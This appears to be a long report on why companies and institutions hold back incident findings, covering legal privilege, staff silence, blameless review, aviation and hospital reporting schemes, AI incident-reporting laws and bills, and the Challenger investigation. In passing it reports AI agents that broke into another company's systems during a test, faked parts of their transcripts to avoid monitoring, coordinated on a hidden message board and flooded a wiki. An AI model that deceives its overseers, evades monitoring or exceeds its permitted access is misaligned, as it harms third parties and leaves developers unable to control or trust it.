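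For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with data breaches, including lawyers, technical investigators and insurers. They found that lawyers frequently told investigators not to recommend improvements, restricted the investigators' direct contact with the company, and limited which employees could see their conclusions. Lawyers also insisted on investigators who didn't know the company's systems well, since an existing relationship, like Capital One's with Mandiant, can weaken a claim to legal privilege.

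*Lessons Lost* (2023), a related paper by the three and Rainer Böhme, drew on 69 interviews and an online workshop to check the findings. It reported that lawyers often advised investigators not to write down repair steps or produce a formal report. An engineer who joins the company a year later may therefore have no way to learn what went wrong.

These studies are good evidence that the practice exists and that people in the field regard it as common. They don't show what share of investigations it affects, because the researchers chose interviewees for expertise rather than sampling breaches at random. The researchers also didn't test whether companies with no written report suffered more breaches later. Some interviewees also had a stake in the subject, since technical investigators may resent working under lawyers.

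The incentive also applies to AI incidents. Lawyers took part in OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face break-in, but the company still published the warnings its staff had missed, so legal caution didn't keep all the damaging facts private. Outsiders can't tell whether the experts who assisted the lawyers also wrote a blunter version, or gave some of their conclusions only in conversation.

### Shares and the right to criticise

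In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. People with shares still to sell have a reason to avoid bad publicity. But in experiments by Moore and his colleagues, how agents were paid made no significant difference to their private estimates. If the same is true at AI companies, shares may affect what staff are willing to say in public more than what they conclude.

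Until 2024, OpenAI's contracts tied former employees' shares to their silence about the company. In May that year, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, expected to give up shares worth most of his family's wealth.

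Altman replied that the company had never taken back anyone's shares and that he hadn't known about the provision allowing it to. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the company this power. Chief executives sign plenty of documents without reading every clause, so his signature doesn't prove that he knew.

Within days, OpenAI dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. It said it would not cancel shares that people had already earned. OpenAI could still have excluded former staff from the occasional sales at which employees of a private company can turn shares into cash, but CNBC reported in June that it had agreed to treat current and former staff alike.

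After these changes, former employees were free to criticise OpenAI but not to reveal its confidential information. They could call a launch reckless, for example, but might still break a contract by publishing the test results behind that view. According to a Longterm Wiki summary, a US senator wrote to Altman in August 2024 about agreements that might stop staff from reporting safety concerns to regulators.

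The exit agreements are the clearest documented case of pressure on staff at an AI company, because the threat was in writing. They limited what people could say publicly after leaving, but did not directly affect what the company investigated. Nobody can count how much criticism they prevented, because people who signed were not allowed to disclose that they had signed.

A stock-market listing may add pressure. Before a US company lists, its lawyers restrict its public statements, and executives want a high share price. But investors can sue if the prospectus omits an important risk, so banks and their lawyers will ask about incidents that the company might prefer not to discuss. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary, mentions that OpenAI, while preparing to list, dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored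 catastrophic risks. OpenAI gave the team's work to other groups. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't show that the listing was the reason.

### Launch dates

A fixed launch date can limit what staff have time to examine. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week to meet its May launch date. One person told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. In September 2026, however, the company cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had reportedly been more deceptive than earlier models in internal tests.

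Launches also affected when the public learned about models' bad behaviour. In September, OpenAI admitted in a passage quoted by ITPro that it had often either held back findings on misalignment until it had several to report together, or put them in the document for a new model. A finding could therefore wait for the next product and then appear in a long document where few people would notice it.

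OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the day before the wiki story, but no source has said that it kept quiet to protect the launch. At the launch, OpenAI disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" than its predecessor, which Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, criticised in a letter to Altman. That disclosure suggests the company was not trying to avoid all unwelcome safety news that week.

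### Research that companies would rather not publish

Companies often review staff research before publication to protect trade secrets, but the reviewers can also change its conclusions. In December 2020 Reuters obtained internal messages from Google. In one, a senior manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a paper about systems that recommend videos and other content. A draft had warned that such systems could spread disinformation and produce discriminatory results, but the published version said instead that they could promote accurate information and fairness. The evidence is unusually good because outsiders could see the instruction and compare the text before and after it.

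The evidence from OpenAI's economic research team is weaker. WIRED reported in December 2025 that at least two members had left in recent months and that four people close to the matter thought the company had become reluctant to publish research on economic harm from AI. One of those who left, the economist Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message to colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and advocacy for OpenAI.

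OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the team does rigorous work to help the company, policymakers and the public understand AI's effects, including possible disruption. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should discuss difficult subjects but also build solutions, because it was responsible for releasing the technology.

Kwon's argument reasonably describes a company's job, but it gives managers a reason to hold back a finding until they have something to offer alongside it. The reporting didn't identify a completed study that OpenAI had blocked, and a team can disagree about its purpose without anyone suppressing a result. The departures show that Cunningham, at least, thought the pressure was real. If colleagues agreed, some may have stopped proposing studies they expected the company to dislike, in which case pressure over publication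 would have started to limit what they investigated.

Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on preparing for advanced AI, described a similar difficulty when he left in October 2024. He wrote that the company had become so prominent, and people reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. He also thought companies could reasonably restrict some publications. His account is useful because he signed it and had no obvious quarrel with the company, but like Cunningham's, it came from someone who was leaving.

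### Careers and loyalty

Employees may keep quiet even when no contract or lawyer prevents them from speaking. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees from various industries, and 85% remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a manager. The most common reason they gave was fear of being seen as negative or as a troublemaker. The sample is too small to represent the whole workforce, and because the question covered any occasion in a career, the figure doesn't show how often people keep quiet.

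If an engineer doesn't mention a worry, the company never investigates it, and outsiders have no document to request. OpenAI's new rule that any employee can flag a case should make speaking up easier, but it doesn't remove the awkwardness of flagging a colleague's project just before a launch.

Many of the people who talk about these companies won't give their names. They include all the insiders in the Reuters story and an OpenAI employee, quoted in Time magazine and then by Blumenthal, who said that related incidents had "been happening for a while" internally. In June 2024, 13 people signed an open letter asking AI companies not to punish staff who criticise them over risks, and six of them signed anonymously. Either fear for their careers or a confidentiality agreement could explain this.

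Loyalty is just as hard to separate from money. When OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. They may have believed the board had made a terrible mistake, but the crisis also put at risk a pending sale of employees' shares that would value the company at $86 billion. Some probably signed because everyone around them had. The signatures show that staff overwhelmingly took one side in public, but reveal little about what they thought of the board's complaint that Altman had not been candid.

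### Does candour cost as much as companies fear?

Some evidence suggests that admitting a failure can benefit a company, which would weaken the rationale for these pressures. In *Mea Culpa* (2004), Fiona Lee, Christopher Peterson and Larissa Tiedens found in a laboratory experiment that people thought better of a company that blamed poor results on causes it could control than of one that blamed outside circumstances. They also studied 21 years of annual reports from 14 companies and found that companies that blamed bad events on internal, controllable causes had higher share prices a year later.

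Lee and her colleagues thought that such companies look as if they are in control, which fits Salancik and Meindl's explanation of why managers of volatile companies accepted blame. But Staw and his colleagues found that share prices rose more over the following month at companies that gave more self-enhancing explanations. Lee's result concerns a year, so the two need not conflict, but neither shows that the explanations moved the price. A company with good prospects may find it easier to admit a mistake. Shareholders also already knew about many of the bad results, so Lee and her colleagues were comparing ways of explaining a failure rather than comparing disclosure with silence.

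The University of Michigan's hospitals provide a closer test, because they began telling patients about errors that the patients might not have discovered. From 2001 the hospitals investigated injuries and explained to patients what had happened. They apologised and offered compensation if they judged the care unreasonable, and otherwise defended it.

Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) compared claims against the hospitals before and after the change, using 1,131 claims from 1995 to 2007.

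| Measure | Before | After full introduction |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month, per 100,000 patient visits or stays | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits a month, per 100,000 patient visits or stays | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Total liability costs, adjusted for the number of patients, also fell by about 59%, but the study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years. The hospitals also employed their own doctors and ran their own insurance company, so they could settle a case without persuading an outside insurer. A later study of four Massachusetts hospitals with similar programmes did use comparison hospitals. Some of the four had fewer new claims and lower legal defence costs than the earlier trend predicted, and results did not worsen significantly at any of them. These results suggest that admitting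 errors didn't cause the surge in lawsuits that hospital lawyers had feared.

Hospitals had good reason to fear that disclosing errors would bring more lawsuits. In 2007, David Studdert and colleagues modelled how patients might respond and argued that lawsuits would probably increase. Most patients injured by negligent care never sue, and some don't know anyone made a mistake. Even if an apology calmed many angry patients, it could prompt others to sue. The experience of one Michigan hospital system, which also paid compensation, counts against this prediction, but the argument is still serious for any company whose failures are hard to see.

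Hospitals admit errors privately, to one patient at a time, and can offer that patient money. An AI developer that discloses an incident also tells its competitors, prosecutors and future investors. Disclosing first doesn't guarantee gentler treatment. Anthropic found and announced its own incidents, but Casar's office published letters to both companies accusing them, in the same words, of not taking the incidents seriously enough.

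The pressure to disclose an incident like the wiki depends largely on how likely outsiders are to find out. Nobody had lost money or data on DSEwiki that might have led to a lawsuit, and OpenAI stayed silent until people went looking. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that by 10 September, volunteers in an online group called Swarmchasers said they had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. More searching of this kind makes silence riskier. But volunteers could usually read the agents' posts without learning who ran the agents, and most of the newly found sites had no known link to any company.

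## Blame, legal protection and compulsory investigation

Volunteers can find an incident that a company has kept quiet, but they can't make anyone explain it. Hospitals, airlines and governments have long needed explanations from people reluctant to give them, so they sometimes promise not to punish anyone who talks and sometimes require people to talk.

A *blameless review* looks for the conditions and decisions behind an error and does not punish the person who made it. Its supporters argue that the people closest to a failure know things that logs don't record, such as why an alert looked harmless, and will keep quiet if they expect punishment. An organisation that gives up punishment should therefore get fuller accounts. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database (a public collection of AI failures), credits this approach with making aviation's reporting schemes work and wants AI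 companies to copy it (*Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, 2026).

The first premise needs adjusting for AI, because transcripts record much of what an agent did. Staff are still the main source on human decisions. For example, OpenAI's records show that responders let the cybersecurity test continue on 27 June, but only they can explain what they thought was happening.

### Drug errors in eight hospital units

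Amy Edmondson, a researcher at Harvard, came across evidence for the second premise by accident. In a study published in 1996, she compared eight nursing units in two hospitals over six months, expecting the units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer drug errors. Instead, those units had higher recorded error rates. The highest rate was about ten times the lowest.

Edmondson suspected that the good units were more willing to discuss their mistakes, not that they made more of them. A research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor Edmondson's survey results then visited the units and ranked them by how openly staff talked about errors. The ranking closely matched the recorded error rates.

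Edmondson's study covered only eight units, and nobody knew how many errors each had made. She also didn't change how any unit treated mistakes. The study therefore supports the claim that fear stops people from reporting errors better than it supports the claim that removing punishment gets them to report more. It is also a good reason not to rank AI developers by how many incidents they disclose, since a developer that discloses none may not have looked for any.

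Declaring a workplace blameless isn't enough to convince the people who work there. In a US government survey of staff at several hundred hospitals, published in 2018, fewer than half of the answers indicated that the hospital avoided punishing errors. By then, hospitals had been hearing the case for blameless reporting for nearly two decades.

### Immunity for pilots

Aviation is a better test, because the US government did change the punishment. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had nearly made the same mistake in the same place, and their airline had warned only its own pilots.

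The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports, as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing them.

The immunity is narrow. A pilot who files a report within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but only if the mistake was unintentional, involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of competence. The FAA must also have found no violation by the pilot in the previous five years. Even if the pilot meets these conditions, the FAA can record the new violation.

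NASA has received more than two million reports on these terms. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) calls the scheme the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a body that isn't a regulator, and attributes part of its success to NASA having no power over airlines. The paper also points out that regulators may not want to hear about incidents that make them look bad.

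The reports are strong evidence that people will talk in return for protection. It is harder to judge whether protection makes their accounts fuller, since nobody knows what the same pilots would have written without it. NASA warns that the reports can't show how often a problem occurs, because pilots choose what to send. Immunity removes a motive for hiding facts but not the tendency to slant them, which Moore and his colleagues found even in people with nothing to gain.

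In a longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the FAA's reporting systems. Pilots aren't blamed for these collisions, so this may be close to the upper limit for incident reporting.

The exclusion of accidents would matter for AI. An engineer who saw OpenAI's agents using an improvised message board in late May was in a similar position to a pilot after a near miss, and could have reported it in confidence under a similar scheme. The scheme might then have passed the warning to other developers. The break-in at Hugging Face in July was closer to an accident, so the protection would not have applied.

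Six large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed in March 2025 to share some safety information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to the forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The agreement covers flaws in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities, including autonomy. Yet Anthropic began searching its records only after OpenAI's public post of 21 July. Outsiders don't know what the members had told one another before then, but it evidently hadn't prompted that search.

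### When leaders made the decision

Many critics object that blameless review is most convenient for the people in charge. In the invented case of the deleted backups, a vice-president turned off the step where a person confirmed each deletion. If the company's reviewers think "blameless" means that the review can't mention anyone's decisions, the vice-president escapes scrutiny under a rule meant to protect junior engineers.

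Supporters of *just culture* reply that a review should excuse errors but not recklessness. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, set out a widely used version for American hospitals in 2001. Under it, managers console someone who made a slip, coach someone who drifted into a risky habit without seeing the danger, and punish someone who knowingly took an unjustifiable risk. The British psychologist James Reason had earlier recommended asking whether someone else with the same training might have done the same in the same circumstances. If so, punishing the individual makes little sense.

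Reason's test works well for a tired nurse or an on-call engineer with hundreds of alerts, but less well for executives. If a vice-president switches off a safeguard because customers are demanding a faster agent, another vice-president at the same company might well have done the same. The test would then excuse the decision because everyone at the company takes such risks, even though that is a good reason to worry about the company.

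Hindsight can also make ordinary product work look reckless. If senior managers judge which decisions were reckless, they are unlikely to examine their own first.

Much of the difficulty goes away if the review doesn't decide punishment. The reviewers can record that a vice-president removed a safeguard to make the product faster, and the board can decide separately what should happen to them. This protects executives less than engineers, because everyone at the company will know who the vice-president was. That seems fair, because executives have more power to change the conditions under which others make mistakes, and companies usually pay them to take responsibility.

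### Does the rule protect the company too?

A company that has run a blameless review may want the public to be equally forgiving, but the reasons for protecting an individual mostly don't apply to a company. An engineer may be the only person who knows why an alarm seemed unimportant, whereas a company can search its records and question its staff. The engineer usually didn't choose the staffing, deadlines or monitoring tools, but the company did, and it profited when those choices saved money.

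Blameless review also moves responsibility from the person to the organisation. When reviewers conclude that an engineer ignored an alert because the system sent too many, they are saying that the company should have built a better system. If the company is excused too, nobody is held responsible for the incident.

Like individuals, companies withhold facts that could be used against them. McGregor sees this reluctance in how companies document AI failures, and advises them to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. That might work, but research on data breaches found that lawyers often advised investigators not to write down what needed fixing.

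Wei and Heim explain that one reporting system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because people won't volunteer information to an agency that may fine them for it. They suggest that governments may need a separate system for each purpose. Health care and transport are possible models for the accountability system. In both, the law protects certain statements or documents without excusing the organisation.

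### Telling the people who were harmed

Since 2014, English law has imposed a *duty of candour* on health care providers. The duty followed a public inquiry into terrible care at a hospital in Stafford, which had not been honest enough with patients and families. When an unexpected incident in a patient's care causes death or significant harm, the provider must tell the patient or family as soon as reasonably practicable. It must give a true account of all the facts it then knows, say what further inquiries it will make, and apologise. It must then put this in writing and pass on the results of the inquiries.

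The duty of candour falls on the organisation, so a hospital can treat a nurse's mistake as blameless and still break the law by hiding it from the family. Under a separate law, an apology is not by itself an admission of negligence, which removes a common excuse for not apologising.

Enforcement has been light. The regulator brought its first prosecution in 2020, against a Plymouth hospital trust that had been slow to explain and apologise to the family of a woman who died after a procedure. The court ordered the trust to pay about £12,500, mostly in legal costs. That is trivial for a hospital, though the publicity may have hurt more. The provider also decides whether an incident was serious enough for the duty to apply, so a dishonest provider can avoid it by playing down the harm.

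A similar duty on AI developers would have helped some of the victims of 2026 more than others. Hugging Face could have demanded everything OpenAI knew about the attack, including the signs of trouble that OpenAI published only in late August. The people who run DSEwiki would probably have got nothing, because 17,000 unwanted posts on a quiet website do not amount to significant harm. The duty would not cover near misses, because they have no victims to tell. Because the duty is owed to the victim, a developer could also fulfil it in private, and other developers would learn nothing unless somebody published the account.

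### Investigators who can demand records

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and many serious accidents in other kinds of transport. It can issue subpoenas, inspect wreckage and question witnesses, but it can't fine anyone or change a regulation. It publishes its findings, recommendations and much of the evidence.

Federal law forbids anyone to use the National Transportation Safety Board's analysis or its view of the probable cause in a lawsuit for damages. An airline therefore has less reason to fight over the board's conclusions. It can still lose in court on the facts, because courts allow the factual reports written by the board's investigators and victims can gather their own evidence. Unlike legal privilege, which can keep an expert's opinion secret, the rule lets the public read the board's opinion.

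The board relies heavily on the companies it investigates because they understand their machines best. It invites manufacturers and airlines to take part as "parties", and their engineers help to establish the facts, but they may not send lawyers or insurers, or write the analysis. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, warned around the turn of the century that this arrangement exposed the board to conflicts of interest. Wei and Heim view it more favourably, and think companies cooperate more readily because taking part gives them access to information.

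An accident in January 2024 tested these powers. A panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight over Oregon, and investigators found that the bolts meant to hold it in place were missing when the aircraft left the factory. Two months later, the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told the Senate that Boeing still hadn't named the 25 people on the team that worked on the doors, and Boeing then supplied the names. In June, before the investigation had finished, Boeing gave journalists its own account of the accident, and the board punished the company by cutting off its access to investigative information.

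Boeing could not supply a record of who had removed the panel because its workers hadn't made one, and security video of the work no longer existed. Legal powers can force a reluctant company to hand over evidence, but they can't recover evidence that nobody kept. This is a serious limit for AI incidents too. OpenAI's rebuild of its server in July, for example, wiped the agents' live message board.

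In 2025 the board concluded that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also criticised the FAA's supervision. The board did not blame the workers who had left out the bolts, which shows that a review can avoid blaming individuals and still be severe on their employer.

The aviation model would need changes for AI. An aircraft crash is hard to hide, but an AI developer may be the only one who knows about an incident, so an AI investigator would need a way to learn of incidents. It would also need staff who could search millions of transcripts without relying on the developer's models and engineers. METR had to rely on both at OpenAI.

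### Microsoft's uncorrected explanation

The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration set up in 2022, was the closest the US has come to an NTSB for computer security. Its members were officials and private experts. The board had no power to demand records, but in 2024 it got Microsoft to make a correction the company had delayed for months.

In the summer of 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. They used a stolen Microsoft key, created in 2016, to forge proof of identity. On 6 September 2023, Microsoft published the results of its investigation. It wrote that the key had probably ended up in a file produced by a system crash, and that the hackers had found this file after breaking into an engineer's account.

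Microsoft had not found any crash file containing the key, so it had no evidence for the central part of this detailed explanation. It told the board in November that the post was inaccurate but didn't correct it until 12 March 2024, when the board was finishing its review and had repeatedly asked about a correction. The board found that Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key. It criticised the company for the delay and for telling the public that it had identified the likely root cause.

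Nobody has shown that Microsoft lied in September. It may have sincerely believed its best theory, a common mistake in early accounts. Leaving the theory up after November is much harder to defend, because customers who believed it could conclude that Microsoft had found and closed the security hole, when the company could not rule out others. Anthropic openly withdrew its claim about what Claude believed after about six weeks, whereas Microsoft took more than six months from publication, and four from when it admitted the error to the board.

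The board concluded more broadly that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility for every issue in the report when he testified to Congress that June.

In January 2025, on the first day of the second Trump administration, the Department of Homeland Security ended the membership of everyone on its advisory committees, including the board. The board had been investigating how Chinese hackers got into American telephone companies. Its members were independent of Microsoft, but a president had created the board by executive order, and the next administration could remove all of them with a memo.

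### What AI developers must report

Wei and Heim counted only four jurisdictions with incident-reporting rules specific to general-purpose AI as of November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. New York has since passed its own law, the RAISE Act. The table's EU column combines the AI Act with the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that most leading Western developers have signed to comply with the act.

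| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| What to report | Critical safety incidents | Much the same as California | Serious incidents, such as deaths, major damage or disruption of critical infrastructure |
| To whom | State Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
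| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Explanation | A short statement | A short statement | Causes, in stages, with a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
| Publication | No, but an anonymised annual summary | No, but annual reports by the office | No |
| Staff who speak up | Special protection for some safety staff | General state employment law | EU whistleblower law, since August 2026 |

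California defines incidents narrowly. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The last category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face incident might have qualified under this category because OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own transcripts in July, but this is open to dispute.

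Even a company that reports has little to explain. The text of the law, which CounselStack reproduces, asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain statement" describing it. If OpenAI had reported the break-in, it could have written:

In an incident dated 9 July 2026, models deceived their developer to avoid monitoring. During an internal test, they entered another company's systems without permission. The models were in internal use.

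That seems to cover everything on the list, though it doesn't mention the late-May sighting, the advice of 27 June or the restart of the tests after the server failed. A company that learns more later "may file an amended report" but doesn't have to. A company that left an early explanation uncorrected, as Microsoft did, would not obviously break this rule. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes, but most mistaken accounts of an incident are not about catastrophe.

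The public won't see the filing either, because California has exempted these reports from its public records law. CalMatters (2025) reported that legislators and the governor may receive them, but without anything the company calls a trade secret. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027 and will contain only anonymised, combined information. It may reveal very little if, for example, two companies have reported three incidents between them.

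European rules come closer to requiring an explanation. Signatories of the code promise to describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, including which inputs and failed safeguards contributed. They must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks. Reporting in stages addresses a fair complaint from the Frontier Model Forum, which warned in May 2026 that deadlines that assume a finished analysis will produce "premature and unreliable reports". But the reports go to officials, who have to keep business secrets. The Commission wouldn't even disclose when it had received OpenAI's report on the German wiki.

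The Forum regards incident reporting as a one-way notice from a company to an authority, as it is under most of these laws. It also wants near misses to be shared voluntarily rather than reported by law, so that regulators aren't overwhelmed by minor cases. That concern is reasonable, but the late-May sighting would have counted as a minor case and been exempt from mandatory reporting.

### Protection for staff who speak up

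An employee can provide the explanation that a company's filing leaves out. Since January 2026, California has protected staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Companies may not retaliate against them for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep whoever uses it informed about what happens to their report.

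An engineer who comes across a problem while working on something else may fall outside the special protection. LawAI notes that the law's reporting duties are binding, so breaking them violates state law, which can trigger whistleblower protections. But the engineer would first have to work out whether the incident was reportable, which even a lawyer might find hard. These protections don't clearly cover talking to a journalist, as the sources for Reuters' story on the wiki did.

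The EU's whistleblower directive offers broader protection. It can cover someone who goes public after official channels have failed, or when the public is in imminent danger. It is doubtful that the directive would be much help to an engineer in San Francisco.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report broken laws or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to get the Senate to pass it quickly in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

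### Bills after the summer of 2026

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and let the department order them to slow or shut down a system. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The break-in began during a test and mainly involved an unreleased model, so the bill as written would probably not have required a report on it.

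The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day, goes further. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists loss of control as a reportable incident and does not mention that anyone must be injured. Companies would report to a new official in the Commerce Department and could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Large developers would have an independent audit every year and publish a redacted version. The summary describes no provision for publishing the incident reports.

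As introduced, the bill would also have stopped states from adding their own reporting duties. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, has since proposed letting stronger state laws survive, but she had not released the full text by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new version would also expand incident reporting. Her Republican co-sponsor has not yet agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

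On 19 November, three other representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would also make incident reporting compulsory and leave states free to do more. Rep. Sara Jacobs complained in her office's statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that companies "write their own rules while their own models break out of test environments".

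Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in September it wants mandatory national rules, including on incident reporting, as Senator Josh Hawley was demanding documents about the Hugging Face incident and complaining that the company had "redacted many important details". Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump prefers what he calls "self-policing", and that the accord he signed with the heads of the leading AI companies in September is voluntary.

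Most of these bills would give officials more notices. Only the ROOT CAUSE Act, which two representatives introduced on 18 November, would create a body to explain incidents, the National Cyber and AI Investigations Board. The board would look for the root causes of major cyber incidents and recommend changes. Like the NTSB, it would have no power to regulate, and its reviews would not assign liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*.

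The bill's new board would cover the break-in at Hugging Face, but not a model that flatters vulnerable users. The bill's rules on access to information will be very important, since the old Cyber Safety Review Board could only request information. The new board would be harder to abolish, because ending it would take an act of Congress. But it would still be part of the Department of Homeland Security, which dismissed the old board in the middle of an investigation.

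## What historians add, and what they need

A board like the one in the ROOT CAUSE Act would ask what caused a particular incident. Investigators start from the harm and work backwards until they find something someone can fix. Historians ask how each decision looked to the people who made it, and how an organisation's habits formed over years. They try to read records in the order people wrote them, because starting from the outcome invites hindsight bias.

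After the Hugging Face break-in, an investigator would want to know which safeguard could have stopped the agents. A historian would also want to know why the on-call staff thought on 27 June that the test could continue. The answer depends partly on how many similar alerts the staff had seen and how those had usually turned out, so the historian would have to read the records of weeks when nothing went wrong.

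### Two explanations of the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in one of the booster rockets. A presidential commission quickly established this, and also found that engineers at the company that made the boosters had argued against launching in such cold weather. NASA's managers went ahead anyway. The commission concluded that the managers had been under heavy pressure to keep to the schedule, had broken NASA's own rules, and had not told their superiors about the engineers' objections.

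The sociologist Diane Vaughan believed this at first. She was looking for a case of misconduct by an organisation that didn't seek profit, and the commission seemed to have found one. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how archival research changed her mind. In the thirteenth month of her research, she checked the three most controversial alleged rule violations against NASA's procedures and found that the managers had followed the rules each time.

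She started again and reconstructed every decision about the boosters from 1977 onwards. The National Archives held more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents that the commission had collected, and about 9,000 pages of transcripts from 160 interviews. Most of the interviewees had never testified in public. Several of the commission's most damaging pieces of evidence looked different in context.

| Evidence | How the commission read it | What Vaughan found |
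|---|---|---|
| The words "acceptable risk" on charts for the boosters | NASA was playing Russian roulette, in the words of one member, the physicist Richard Feynman | The same words appeared on charts for other parts, because a NASA procedure required engineers to judge every remaining risk |
| A manager's repeated waivers of a "launch constraint" | The manager ignored a rule | The constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record of an exception after that review |
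| A 1977 memo by Leon Ray, a NASA technician | Ray called the design of the joint unacceptable | Ray wrote that making no change was unacceptable, and later helped to make the changes |
| A 1985 warning of "catastrophe" by Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster company | Managers ignored an alarm | "Catastrophe" was an official category of failure, which NASA applied to more than 700 parts |

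The last row is the least convincing. Boisjoly also wrote in his memo that he honestly feared losing a flight and the people on it, which is hard to read as routine paperwork. But the other three rows are serious corrections that anyone can check against the documents.

Vaughan's own explanation was that NASA had gradually got used to the damage. The designers had not expected hot gas to erode the O-rings. When it did, engineers treated the erosion as a possible danger, analysed it, and calculated that the joint could tolerate that much and more. The shuttle flew again without an accident, and the decision to accept the erosion became a precedent. When worse damage appeared, they repeated the process, starting from the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people come to accept as normal what they would once have treated as a warning.

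She gave three reasons why it continued for years. First, each precedent made the next decision look reasonable. Second, NASA's shortage of money and crowded schedule made compromise seem like ordinary engineering. One manager told her he had spent far more time on faulty parachutes, because a booster that sank was expensive. Third, less information reached each higher level of review. Engineers argued all day over thick packets of charts, but the most senior reviewers got two pages and ten minutes. At each stage, managers and engineers had agreed that the boosters were safe enough to fly, and those engineers included the ones who objected on the last night.

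If Vaughan is right, replacing a few reckless managers would not have prevented another accident, because their successors would have inherited the same precedents.

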